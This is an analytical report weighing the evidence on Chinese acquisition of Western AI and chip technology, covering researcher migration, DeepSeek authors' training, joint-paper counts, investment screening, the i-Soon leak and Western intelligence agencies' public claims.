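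After returning to China, Young Thousand Talents recruits published 27% more papers than their peers abroad, and 144% more as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of a laboratory (Stanford SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*). Much of the 27% advantage disappeared after adjustment for the recruits' larger budgets and teams.

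This suggests that the programme worked mainly by giving good young scientists their own laboratories earlier than American universities would have. The result can be explained without stolen knowledge, but the study cannot rule it out, because a publication count does not show where an idea came from. The study covers academic science as a whole and offers little evidence about engineers whom Qiming may be hiring for chip companies.

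Most Chinese scientists who train in the United States still stay there. More than nine in ten Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were in the country five years later. The share for more recent graduates had fallen to about 83% by 2023, according to Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*.

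Figures for AI are similar. MacroPolo, an American think tank that has since closed, studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading AI conference. Among those in the top fifth who worked in the United States, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did.

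If few researchers pass secrets to China, screening them by background will mostly flag innocent people. The true number is unknown, but if it were ten out of 10,000 researchers with Chinese degrees, a check that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would flag about 500 innocent people. They would make up 98% of the list. Screening by conduct, such as an undeclared contract or an unusual download, starts with a much shorter list.

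### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, surprised American competitors in January 2025 with a model that could reason about as well as one of OpenAI's best. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) examined where the people behind it had gained their expertise. They searched OpenAlex, a free database of scientific publications, for the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers and found workplaces or universities listed for 201 of them.

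More than half of these, 111 people, had listed only Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year. Only seven had moved from China to the United States and remained there. Zegart and Johnston, of Stanford University, conclude that China can now train leading AI researchers at home, and that many of those who come to the United States take their skills back to China.

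In June 2026, the Hoover Institution, the Stanford research centre that published the study, added two newer papers, bringing the number of authors to 356. The share with careers only in China was almost unchanged at 53.5%. Eighty authors had some American affiliation, and most of them were now in China.

The database has probably confused some authors with other people of the same name. The American institutions it lists for DeepSeek's authors include a children's hospital, a cancer centre, the drug company Pfizer and ORCID, an organisation that issues identity numbers to researchers. The study describes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although published profiles place his education and career in China.

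Mistakes of this kind mostly add foreign affiliations that a person never had, so the true share of home-trained researchers may be higher than the study's figure. There is also a smaller error in the other direction, because OpenAlex takes affiliations from publications and would miss a master's degree in California if the student published nothing there.

The study covers legal movement, and the researchers' affiliations don't show whether anyone also took a secret. But they do make it hard to argue that DeepSeek depended on people whom a talent programme had brought back to China, since most of its researchers had apparently never left.

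### Counting joint papers

Since 2024 much of the American debate about universities has relied on counts of scientific papers. To produce these counts, an investigator lists Chinese institutions that do military research, then searches a database for papers co-written by someone at one of those institutions and someone at an American university. Many papers also name the grants that paid for the work, so the investigator can trace American public money.

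Republicans on the House Select Committee on the CCP have produced the best-known counts of joint research with China. Their first report, published in September 2024, argued that federal research money had helped China advance in AI, nuclear technology and other fields. *Fox in the Henhouse* followed a year later and identified about 1,400 papers from Pentagon-funded research with Chinese partners between June 2023 and June 2025. More than half involved organisations in China's defence research and industrial base, and about 700 grants worth over $2.5 billion had supported the papers, according to The Republic's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military*.

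*Containment Breach*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, applied the method to the Department of Energy for the same two years. It found about 4,350 papers, of which around 2,200 had partners linked to Chinese defence. Some partners were among the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to the arms industry.

The $2.5 billion in the Pentagon report is the total value of all grants connected in any way with a joint paper, so it is far more than the value of any help China can have received. The average grant was worth about $3.6 million and led to two of the counted papers. Most of a grant that size probably paid for other work, and the American team may have spent all of it in the United States.

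CRSI (2026), a Virginia non-profit that studies research security, used a narrower list made up of Chinese defence laboratories and examined papers going back to 2019. Bloomberg Government's *US Funded $1 Billion in Research With Chinese Labs, Report Says* (2026) reported that CRSI put the American funding at $943.5 million and concluded that security policies had failed. The narrower list makes the military connection more convincing, since a large university can have one weapons institute and hundreds of unrelated departments. But papers from 2019 reflect work that began before many of the current rules, so they are poor evidence that those rules failed.

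Critics of these counts also object that a shared paper may involve very little contact. One author may have contributed a data set by email, or moved to the Chinese institution after finishing the research. Such a paper counts the same as one that came out of three years of work in the same laboratory.

None of these reports is limited to AI. The closest is a December 2025 report by the research firm Strategy Risks and HRF, a human rights organisation. They examined two state-backed Chinese AI laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai institute SAIRI, which had written about 3,000 papers with foreign researchers since 2020. The partners included MIT, Stanford and Oxford, and the papers acknowledged money from American, British and European public funders. NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* says the universities did not answer questions about the report.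 The report's main accusation is that the two laboratories support surveillance and repression. That is a serious reason to avoid them, but a different one from military use.

The papers were public, so a Chinese weapons designer could have read them without any American partner. Joint research adds practical knowledge that authors leave out, such as which approaches failed and how to make the code run. The counts show that many American researchers worked with institutions that also serve China's army, but they do not measure how much of this knowledge passed between the partners, in which direction, or whether it improved any weapon.

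### The allegations about Stanford

In May 2025 the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, alleged that China was running a wide intelligence-gathering campaign at Stanford University, with AI among its main targets. Its investigation drew on more than a dozen interviews with professors, students and outside experts, most of whom spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation.

The newspaper's most detailed story is about someone who called himself Charles Chen and pretended to be a Stanford student. He contacted a student on social media, offered to pay for a trip to Beijing and knew things about her that she had not told him. Experts who helped her thought he was probably an MSS agent. Their explanation is plausible, but the newspaper does not publish evidence that would let readers check it. Nearly all the students he contacted were women who studied China, so the incident is also weak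 evidence of espionage against AI research.

The claims about technology rely more on unnamed sources. Anonymous faculty members said that Chinese students and visitors were collecting research methods and software, particularly in AI and robotics. An anonymous expert said that "a select number" of Stanford's roughly 1,129 Chinese students reported to the Communist Party, but gave no figure. Others said that students on Chinese government scholarships had to send Chinese diplomats regular reports about their research. A funder can have ordinary reasons to ask for progress reports, but a student with family in China may find it hard to refuse if an official then asks for more.

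The newspaper cites one court case. In 2020 prosecutors accused Chen Song, a visiting researcher in neurology, of hiding her membership of the Chinese army to get a visa. She had said her service ended in 2011. Prosecutors also alleged she had sent reports on her Stanford research to a Chinese government body. The article does not mention that hers was one of the cases prosecutors dropped in July 2021.

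Stanford University's *Statement in response to Stanford Review article* (2025) neither confirmed nor denied the article's specific claims. The university said it was looking into them and had contacted federal law enforcement. It also said it does no secret research, and asked readers to distinguish between the threat posed by the Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese students and staff on its campus.

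Some of the anonymous accounts may well be true, since fear of retaliation is a good reason to withhold a name. The accounts justify an investigation, but they are too few and too hard to check to support the newspaper's conclusion about a university-wide campaign. They also do not identify any AI technology that China obtained.

### Open research and the new restrictions

American policy on university research goes back to a 1985 presidential directive. Under it, the government may keep classified work secret, but universities should normally be free to publish fundamental research and share it with anyone.

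In 2019 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, asked JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, often on secret matters, whether keeping such research open still made sense. *Fundamental Research Security* (2019), JASON's report, accepted that foreign governments were exploiting American openness. But it concluded that universities could handle many of the problems as breaches of research integrity, as they do other undisclosed conflicts of interest. It considered the benefits of openness and foreign talent a strong argument against closing off whole fields. The Association of American Universities (AAU), whose members depend on foreign students, welcomed the report.

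JASON reaffirmed its advice in 2024. It noted that academic research had moved closer to practical use and that China had become a competitor of similar strength, according to slides from COGR, another association of research universities. The first change is especially relevant to AI, where a company can use a new training method within weeks of reading about it. This weakens the old assumption that fundamental research is many years away from a product or a weapon, but it does not help anyone decide which papers to restrict, because the same method may be used in both a chatbot and a drone.

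Supporters of tighter rules reply that the government can stop paying for work with China's defence laboratories without closing a field. In a memo of 9 December 2025, the Pentagon barred companies on its list of Chinese military firms from fundamental research awards and ordered new checks on grants, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI*. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the committee, wants every federal agency to apply the same ban.

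The NSF followed in July 2026. It will not let researchers use its money to work with any institution on the government's restricted lists, or with that institution's employees. Previously, it weighed the risks and benefits of each collaboration (Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*).

The Pentagon also told 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money, according to *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026). On 19 October, the Pentagon announced that the reviews had ended more than 80 collaborations with Chinese organisations. In *Moolenaar* (2026), the House Select Committee on the CCP praised the result but did not say that any of the collaborations had leaked secret or unpublished work. The SIRA Act, Moolenaar's bill to extend the ban to the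 whole government, had not become law by then.

Visa rules affect many more people. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to some Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's army. A broader rule, published on 17 July 2026, covers foreign students from every country. They could previously stay for as long as their studies lasted. From 15 September the rule was to give them a fixed period, generally no more than four years, after which they would need the immigration service's approval to continue (General (2026), in *Indian, Chinese students look beyond US as Trump tightens student visa rules*).

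The Trump administration says its tougher visa rules for foreign students and Chinese journalists will reduce visa fraud and protect national security, but legal experts have condemned them (Quaggin, 2026, *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students*). China hinted that it would retaliate. *Trump Administration Is Reviving a Visa Rule That Could Disrupt Higher Education* (Boggs, 2026) warns that the change could disrupt teaching and research.

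The funding bans fit the evidence better than the visa rule. They apply to named institutions, and an American researcher can comply by choosing another partner, although the lists may include universities where most people do harmless work. The visa rule's four-year limit applies equally to spies and other doctoral students. An American doctorate in computer science often takes five or six years, so many honest students would have to apply for an extension, while someone who came to copy a laboratory's files could do so in the first term.

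The United States may also lose some researchers who would have stayed without the rule. More Indian and Chinese students are reportedly considering universities in Europe and Asia.

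## Chinese state acquisition plans and foreign investment

China's government lists much of the foreign technology it wants in public development plans. Ministries, diplomats and intelligence services look for that technology, and Chinese investors can buy stakes in the companies that own it.

### What the plans ask for

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its main plan for AI. The goals were for China to catch up with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In the plan, the State Council admitted that China lacked major original results in core algorithms and high-end chips and had far too few leading researchers (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017).

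Most of the plan concerns research, education and industry inside China. A short passage on foreign resources describes methods that can all be legal. In it, the State Council promised to help strong Chinese AI companies buy foreign firms, take stakes in them, make venture investments and open research centres abroad. It also wanted to bring in top foreign scientists through talent programmes and looser arrangements such as consulting.

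Ministries then wrote their own versions. The industry ministry's three-year plan of December 2017 added measurable targets, according to DigiChina's *Translation*. William Hannas and Huey-meei Chang of CSET point out in *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (2019) that the ministry wanted to attract experts "by various means", which could include almost any method, including offering a good salary.

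China's legislature approved the current five-year plan on 12 March 2026. The economist Martin Chorzempa, in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. According to the translation in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government wants better AI chips, very large computing clusters and research towards general AI. It also wants to support experts recruited overseas and make full use of "national-level acquisition funds". The passage about these funds covers financing for Chinese technology companies and does not mention buying foreign ones.

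MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) links AI to the plan's promise of "extraordinary measures". In the full text, that promise covers a list of technologies that begins with integrated circuits and omits AI, which has a separate section. The next few sentences are about prizes, funding and the assignment of researchers, so the phrase is poor evidence of a coded order to steal. However, the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) warns that what China calls indigenous innovation can include adapting foreign technology and rebranding it as Chinese.

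A state plan is good evidence of demand for the technologies it covers. It helps explain why a state-backed fund might pay more for a foreign chip designer than the company seems to be worth. It is much weaker evidence about any particular theft, because the plans cover nearly every advanced industry, so almost anything worth stealing would match them.

A plan also doesn't show that China obtained what it sought. The State Council listed high-end chips as a weakness in 2017, and nine years later the government was still calling for breakthroughs in them. Ben Murphy, who manages translation at CSET, described the current plan in DigiChina's forum as "long on aspirations and short on specifics".

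### Libraries, diplomats and associations

The least secret part of China's collection effort is reading foreign publications. The science ministry has an institute that gathers scientific literature, and the armed forces have their own. CSET traces the system to rules from 1958 and estimates that it employs about 100,000 collectors, analysts and field operatives. The Chinese word *qingbao* means both information and intelligence, so someone whose title translates as "intelligence worker" may have a job indexing journals. This work can be very useful for AI because researchers have published so many of their methods.

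The science ministry also has more than 140 technology diplomats in embassies and consulates in 52 countries. Chinese companies fill in forms describing the technology they lack, and the diplomats look for foreign companies or laboratories that might supply it. The ministry publishes the results in a monthly bulletin. Diplomats and overseas Chinese associations then arrange events where Chinese investors can meet the foreign firms.

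*China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021) analyses 642 projects from the bulletins of 2015 to 2020, 27% of which involved AI or machine learning. The most projects came from Russia (112), followed by the United States (77). China's consulate in Houston, which the American government closed in 2020, had found 89% of the American projects.

The study also examined whether China got what was on the list. From a random sample of 30 companies, it concluded that Chinese firms had acquired technology from 14. There was too little information to tell for another eight.

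The figure of 14 is probably too high. The study counts one South Korean company because it attended a conference in Chengdu, and a British one because a software developer took a job in Shenzhen. In at least three cases the contact with China came before the diplomats' report, in one of them by more than three years. The study also has no comparison group, and many technology companies do business in China without diplomats' help.

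A case outside the sample is more convincing. In January 2016, diplomats in Belgium recommended a partnership with Leuven Instruments, which supplies chipmaking equipment. Eleven months later, the company and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a joint venture in Jiangsu. The deal was legal and brought a Chinese state institute into a field where China badly needed help.

Hannas and Chang count about two dozen major associations of Chinese scientists and engineers in the United States. Some pass on recruitment notices or present members' projects to Chinese cities. One group in Virginia offered the city of Tangshan two AI projects in 2010 and proposed eight in 2019. Hannas and Chang call such channels "extralegal", meaning that the legality of the transfers is unknown because nobody outside checks them. They add that some associations are loosely organised guilds, while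 others may be close enough to the Chinese government to have to register as foreign agents. Membership alone is therefore very weak evidence of a scientist's ties to that government.

### How much Beijing directs

*China's Quest for Foreign Technology* (2020), DGAP's announcement of a book edited by Hannas and Didi Kirsten Tatlow, describes a "vast and deliberate system" for finding and transferring foreign technology. Hannas made a similar case in a 2013 book written with James Mulvenon and Anna Puglisi. In *Chinese Industrial Espionage*, a review published by the CIA, Munoz called that book the most thorough account to date of China's open and covert methods.

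Other scholars think outsiders overestimate how coordinated the Chinese state is. UnHerd's *The myth of monolithic China* (2021), by a scholar who co-wrote *Fractured China*, argues that central policy is often vague and that competing interests shape what happens locally. ITIF's *A Policymaker's Guide to China's Technology Security Strategy* (2025) likewise describes a mixture of commands, market forces and creative local interpretation. According to The China Project's *China is the U.S.'s techno-security bogeyman*, the political scientist Tai Ming Cheung rejects the idea that military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology between civilian organisations and the armed forces, pervades all of Chinese society.

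These arguments concern Chinese government in general rather than Hannas's work, but his findings are partly consistent with them. He and Chang could follow a priority from a State Council directive through the ministries to recruitment notices and the minutes of overseas associations, but they usually could not trace the collection of a particular technology to the office that wanted it. They call much of the network "disorganized and duplicative" and say it grew mostly from ad hoc initiatives. They also judge that the main practices for transferring AI are not illegal. The evidence fits a government that sets priorities, offers rewards and leaves many people to compete for them.

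### The intelligence services

The MSS runs many of its foreign operations through departments and bureaus in the provinces and large cities. Yanjun Xu, who sought GE's fan blade technology, worked for the Jiangsu department. American prosecutors have linked hacking groups to MSS offices in Tianjin, Guangdong, Hubei and Hainan.

In the Hainan case, announced in 2021, prosecutors accused three MSS officers of running hackers through a front company and recruiting some of them with help from universities. The hackers allegedly stole technology for self-driving vehicles, among much else. China called the accusations fabricated, and the case has not gone to trial.

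China's armed forces collect intelligence separately. An intelligence bureau under the military's joint staff handles human sources. Hacking units like the one Mandiant exposed in 2013 moved into a new Strategic Support Force under reforms that began in 2015. In 2024, China dissolved that force and created a separate Cyberspace Force. According to Janes, the current five-year plan gives priority to AI and unmanned systems in modernising the armed forces, so military intelligence has good reason to seek both.

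### What Article 7 requires

Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. Anyone who obstructs the agencies' lawful work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted in serious cases.

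Lawyers disagree about how far this duty goes. In 2018 the telecoms company Huawei gave American regulators an opinion by two lawyers at Zhong Lun, a Chinese firm. The lawyers argued that the law did not authorise agencies to make a manufacturer plant spyware in its equipment and did not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries abroad. They could also cite Article 8, which requires the agencies to respect the rights of individuals and organisations.

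Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that such limits mean little when no independent court will enforce them against the security services. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling also read the law broadly and thought it could apply to Chinese citizens abroad and to foreign companies' subsidiaries in China. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School considers the concern about Article 7 misplaced, because the article states a general duty and what matters is how much power the Chinese state has in practice.

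Daum and Clarke disagree less than they seem to. A Chinese AI company would have had great difficulty refusing the Ministry of State Security (MSS) before the National Intelligence Law was passed in 2017, and repealing Article 7 of that law would not make refusal much easier. But the MSS has to know that a company has something it wants before it can ask for it.

### The i-Soon files

In February 2024 an unknown person posted more than 500 internal files from i-Soon, a Shanghai hacking contractor, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The contracts, sales brochures and staff chats give the best public view of how Chinese agencies buy stolen information. Two i-Soon employees confirmed the leak to the Associated Press. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter and that China opposes all cyberattacks.

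i-Soon's customers were mostly local offices of the police and the MSS. Some sent lists of targets. In other cases the company broke in first and looked for a buyer later. The prices were surprisingly low: i-Soon charged one local government less than $15,000 for access to a Vietnamese traffic police website, and data from Vietnam's economy ministry went for about $55,000.

The files also record many setbacks, as well as employees' complaints about their pay. In one chat, someone claimed to know of a flaw in software at Britain's Foreign Office, but a manager told him to work on something else because a rival contractor had won the job. A customer who sent a list of British targets, including the Treasury, was told that i-Soon had nothing yet but could work on it. A target list from i-Soon is therefore not proof that anyone broke into the organisations on it.

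In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two police officers. The prosecutors alleged that the company had worked with at least 43 police and MSS bureaus and billed between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into.

Most of the known targets were governments, telecoms companies and critics of the Chinese government, so the files provide little evidence about demand for AI secrets. They do support the view that the state is fragmented, with dozens of offices buying separately from competing contractors.

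### What an investor can learn

Buying into a company can be a cheaper and safer way to learn its secrets than hacking it. A Chinese fund that buys 8% of an American start-up that trains AI models, for example, may get regular reports on the start-up's finances and plans. If the fund also gets a board seat, its representative will hear which experiments failed, which customers are interested and when the next model is due. The founders may volunteer more because they hope the fund will invest again.

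In a joint venture, the foreign company usually licenses its technology to the new business and trains the staff. China long required foreign companies in some industries to form joint ventures in order to enter its market. Economists have found that the Chinese parent company and other firms in the same industry also benefit. A buyer of the whole foreign company gets its patents, source code and employment contracts, although key engineers can still resign.

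In January 2018, Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh published a study of these routes for the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office. They found that Chinese investors took part in 10 to 16% of American venture deals, by value, between 2015 and 2017. They also counted 81 AI financing rounds from 2010 to 2017 that had Chinese participants and raised a total of $1.3 billion.

These figures include other investors' money in the same rounds, so China's share was smaller. Hannas and Chang cite far higher figures from the data company CB Insights, which counted 641 investments worth $19 billion between 2012 and mid-2017. CB Insights also included robotics and virtual reality, and probably defined AI much more loosely. Neither set of figures measures how many investors received technical information.

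Later data suggest that Chinese venture investment in the United States was close to its peak in 2018. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated that it fell from $4.7 billion that year to $2.6 billion in 2019, about 2% of the American total.

### Four companies

The Chinese appliance maker Midea bought Kuka, a German manufacturer of industrial robots, for about €4.5 billion in 2016 and 2017. Midea gained control of Kuka's robot designs and has expanded production in China. American officials made Kuka sell its American aerospace business before the deal closed. Germany allowed the purchase but soon tightened its rules on foreign investment.

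The investment fund Canyon Bridge bought Imagination, a British designer of graphics processors, for £550 million in 2017. Most of the fund's money came from a Chinese state company. President Trump had blocked the fund's bid for the American chipmaker Lattice days before the fund agreed to buy Imagination. In 2020 the state company tried to put four directors on Imagination's board but backed down after British politicians objected. Imagination has licensed designs to Chinese makers of AI chips. The research group UK-China Transparency alleged in 2024 that some of these deals included training that could help the customers design their own processors. Imagination denied any improper transfer.

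Arm, whose processor designs are in almost every smartphone, sold 51% of its Chinese business to a group of investors in 2018 for $775 million. The resulting joint venture received the right to license Arm's designs in China and developed its own AI processors. Arm still owned its designs but lost much of its control over the joint venture. When the joint venture's board dismissed its chief executive in 2020, he stayed for almost two more years because he held the company seal, which makes documents valid under Chinese law.

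Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes simple chips for cars and appliances and has belonged to China's Wingtech since 2019. In September 2025 the Dutch economy minister issued an order that let him block the company's decisions, citing a risk that know-how would leave Europe. Unnamed sources told Reuters that chip designs and machine settings from Nexperia's factory in Manchester had already gone to a Chinese plant. Wingtech denied wrongdoing. After the order, China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which left carmakers short of chips. The minister suspended the order in November.

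The transfer of ownership was legal in all four cases. Nexperia is the only case in which people with apparent knowledge of the company have described specific files moving to China against another government's wishes, and they did so anonymously.

### How governments screen a deal

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments by considering what the buyer might do, how sensitive the target is and how much harm could follow. It has 45 days for a first review and usually another 45 for an investigation. It can approve a deal, demand conditions or send the case to the president, who can block it. Since a 2018 law, the committee can also examine small stakes in companies with critical technology if the investor would get a board or observer seat, private technical information or a say in important decisions. A fund with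 8% of an AI start-up might therefore avoid a review by giving up its seat and its access to technical information.

British law requires advance approval when an investor acquires more than 25% of a company in a sensitive field, including many uses of AI. Ministers can also review smaller stakes that give an investor real influence, as well as sales of individual assets. They first used the law to block a deal in July 2022, when they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a Beijing company, although the deal involved no purchase of shares. Later that year, they made Nexperia sell most of its stake in a chip factory in Wales that it had already bought.

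In the European Union, national governments decide whether to block a foreign investment. The European Commission and other member states can comment on a deal but cannot veto it. Some countries had no screening for years, so a buyer could look for the member state where investing was easiest. In December 2025, negotiators agreed to require every member state to screen investments in certain sensitive technologies, including semiconductors and some kinds of AI.

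Rhodium put Chinese direct investment in the United States at about $46 billion in 2016 and $5 billion in 2018. In the European Union and Britain, it fell from more than €40 billion in 2016 to about €7 billion in 2023, then recovered to €10 billion in 2024. Screening explains only part of the decline, because China also began restricting money leaving the country in late 2016. Much of the newer investment in Europe pays for battery and car factories, where the more advanced technology is often Chinese. China has also begun to guard its own AI companies, and blocked the sale of one, Manus, to Meta.

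## What Western intelligence agencies say, and how far it can be checked

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit sources and compare cases across many victims, so they probably know more about state espionage than any company or court. But they mostly publish conclusions without the evidence. Outsiders can still check whether the agencies agree, how their wording changes and where their numbers come from.

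### The American threat assessments

Each spring the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American agencies, publishes an assessment of threats to the United States. ODNI (2025) said that China was speeding up its technological progress through "licit and illicit means", including investments, talent recruitment, cyber operations and theft of intellectual property. It also judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. It did not say how far theft had advanced China's AI.

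The assessment gave two figures to support the accusation of theft. One was the "hundreds of gigabytes" of intellectual property it said China had stolen from companies in Asia, Europe and North America. The security company Cybereason had described a single Chinese hacking campaign in very similar words in 2022, so the figure may have come from a private firm rather than secret intelligence. The amount of data is also a poor measure of its value, since a training method can be described in a sentence.

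The other figure was that as many as 80% of American economic espionage cases "as of 2021" involved Chinese entities. This is probably the Justice Department's statistic about its own prosecutions. It was four years out of date by then and is based on a small number of cases.

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) does not mention theft of AI or intellectual property. It calls China the "most capable competitor" in AI and attributes its progress to talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships. It still describes China as the most active cyber threat to American companies, and warns that North Korea increasingly uses insiders to get around strong network defences. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, also did not mention AI theft in her Senate testimony (Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to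 SSCI*).

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) points out that the 2026 edition gives AI much more space than earlier ones, which makes the omission surprising. The article also notes that the assessment dropped earlier warnings about AI disinformation after the Trump administration dismantled efforts against it. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the assessment understates cyber risks. The administration was also trying to stabilise relations with China at the time. The change in wording therefore probably reflects political priorities more than new intelligence that theft had declined.

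Five weeks later, the White House made a much stronger accusation when its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in a memo that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to extract American AI models. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes them as breaking into American networks. But according to The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026), the White House accused China of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to collect data from AI systems. This is distillation, which does not require a break-in. China's government regularly rejects American accusations of technology theft.

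### Warnings from the FBI and allied services

In October 2023 the heads of the Five Eyes alliance's domestic security services appeared together in public for the first time, at a meeting with technology executives and investors in California. They accused China of stealing technology on an unprecedented scale and named AI among its targets. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, also worried that China would use AI to make its hacking more effective. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. China's embassy in Washington called the allegations groundless and said China protects intellectual property.

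The services did not describe a specific theft from an AI developer. They advised executives to check investors, staff and partners more carefully, which is sensible even if the threat is smaller than the speakers believed.

Britain made a more specific allegation about AI in September 2026, the Korea Daily reports. MI5 said that a research institution linked to China had paid for academic work on AI and cybersecurity in Britain and quietly passed the results to Chinese intelligence. MI5 suggested that more than 100 researchers might have helped without knowing it. If the results were going to be published anyway, Chinese intelligence may have gained little beyond early access and some influence over the researchers' choice of topics.

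The Netherlands is home to the chip-equipment maker ASML, and its intelligence services concentrate on chips. In 2023 the civilian service, the AIVD, called China the greatest threat to Dutch economic security, and in 2024 the military service said Chinese spies had targeted the chip, aerospace and maritime industries. Germany's domestic service, the BfV, also considers China the main threat in economic and scientific espionage. Its former head compared Russia to a storm and China to climate change. David Vigneault, then head of Canada's intelligence service, was most concerned about universities, and said in 2023 that China was turning their research to military use. China denies such accusations.

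All these services say that China combines legal and illegal methods, and that advanced technology is a main target. Their agreement is weaker evidence than independent reports would be, because the Five Eyes countries share intelligence and often work with the Dutch and Germans, so several services may be repeating one source. But they also have some sources of their own. The Dutch, for example, watched Russian hackers through a security camera.

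After the October 2026 arrest over the recorder at OpenAI, the director of national intelligence spoke of foreign threats to American technology. That month Bill Essayli, the top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, called Chinese espionage "extremely pervasive" (Hagstrom, 2026, *DOJ prosecutor says Chinese espionage is 'extremely pervasive' in US*). His examples, none of which involved stolen AI secrets, were a woman accused of watching a relative of Taiwan's president, a man accused of selling more than $300 million worth of AI chips to China, and a mayor who secretly worked for China.

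The FBI's warnings are often equally broad. Roman Rozhavsky, a senior FBI counterintelligence official, has described threats to industries from the most advanced technology to farming, according to Steptoe's *FBI Warns of Evolving Tactics in Trade Secret Theft and Economic Espionage*.

The agencies sometimes disagree, though their public warnings seldom show it. In November the Korea Daily, citing CNN, reported that the agencies were divided over whether Alice Huang, the businesswoman in the Nvidia affair, was a Chinese intelligence officer or a civilian the state had enlisted.

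### What the FBI counts

In July 2020 Wray said the FBI was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours, or almost 880 a year. Such cases can involve a stolen chip design, a spy in the government, a secret lobbyist or the harassment of a Chinese dissident. Earlier that year he had given a narrower figure of about 1,000 investigations into attempted Chinese theft of American technology.

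By January 2022 he was citing more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal "information or technology". That was about twice the figure from two years earlier, but some of the increase may come from widening the category to include information. He also said the FBI was now opening a China case about every 12 hours, which is about 730 a year and fewer than in 2020. In October 2023 he again put the number of active investigations at around 2,000. By these figures, the workload was very large but roughly stable after 2021, which does not fit well with talk of a rapidly growing threat.

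An open investigation also does not prove a theft. Agents can open a preliminary one based on an allegation, and Anming Hu and Gang Chen were both under investigation before their cases collapsed. The FBI has not said how many of the 2,000 investigations concerned AI.

The number of investigations also depends on how much effort an agency puts into looking. In 2022 McCallum said that MI5 was running seven times as many investigations into Chinese activity as in 2018, but also that it had more than doubled its effort in this area. Nobody outside MI5 can tell how much of the increase came from more Chinese activity and how much from the extra effort.

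The best-known independent list of Chinese espionage against the United States comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Its researchers used public reports to find 224 instances between 2000 and early 2023, or about ten a year. About half involved commercial technology, and the rest involved military technology or information about the government and politicians. The list includes hacking and unproved allegations but leaves out more than 1,200 lawsuits by American companies over intellectual property.

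| Count | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| New FBI cases, at the 2020 rate | All counterintelligence cases related to China | About 880 a year |
| Active FBI investigations, 2023 | Suspected Chinese attempts to steal information | About 2,000 |
| Think tank's list, 2000 to early 2023 | Publicly reported espionage, including allegations | 224 |
| *MIT Technology Review* database, 2018 to 2021 | China Initiative cases, 19 of them with theft or economic espionage charges | 77 |
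| Convictions for economic espionage over AI, to December 2026 | Verdicts that still stand | None |

These numbers can all be correct. Most investigations never produce a public charge, and the think tank could count only what someone had made public. The public record on AI is very small. Only Linwei Ding has been convicted of stealing a major AI developer's secrets in a case where prosecutors alleged that a foreign state would benefit. Including self-driving cars adds the convictions of Xiaolang Zhang and Anthony Levandowski, but prosecutors did not accuse either of them of helping a state.

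### Estimates of yearly losses

The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, says the FBI estimates that theft by China alone costs the United States $200 billion to $600 billion a year. The site adds that the true figure is almost certainly higher. The FBI has published a range of $225 billion to $600 billion, but that range comes from a 2017 report by a private commission of former officials and business leaders, and it is not limited to China. It includes counterfeit goods, pirated software and trade secrets taken by anyone, including other Americans.

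Trade secrets account for most of the total, between $180 billion and $540 billion. The commission took a 2014 study's estimate that trade-secret theft costs an advanced economy 1 to 3% of its annual output, and applied it to an American economy of about $18 trillion. It did not add up known thefts. The 2014 study had reached its percentages by looking at the size of other illegal or hidden activities, such as tax evasion and corruption.

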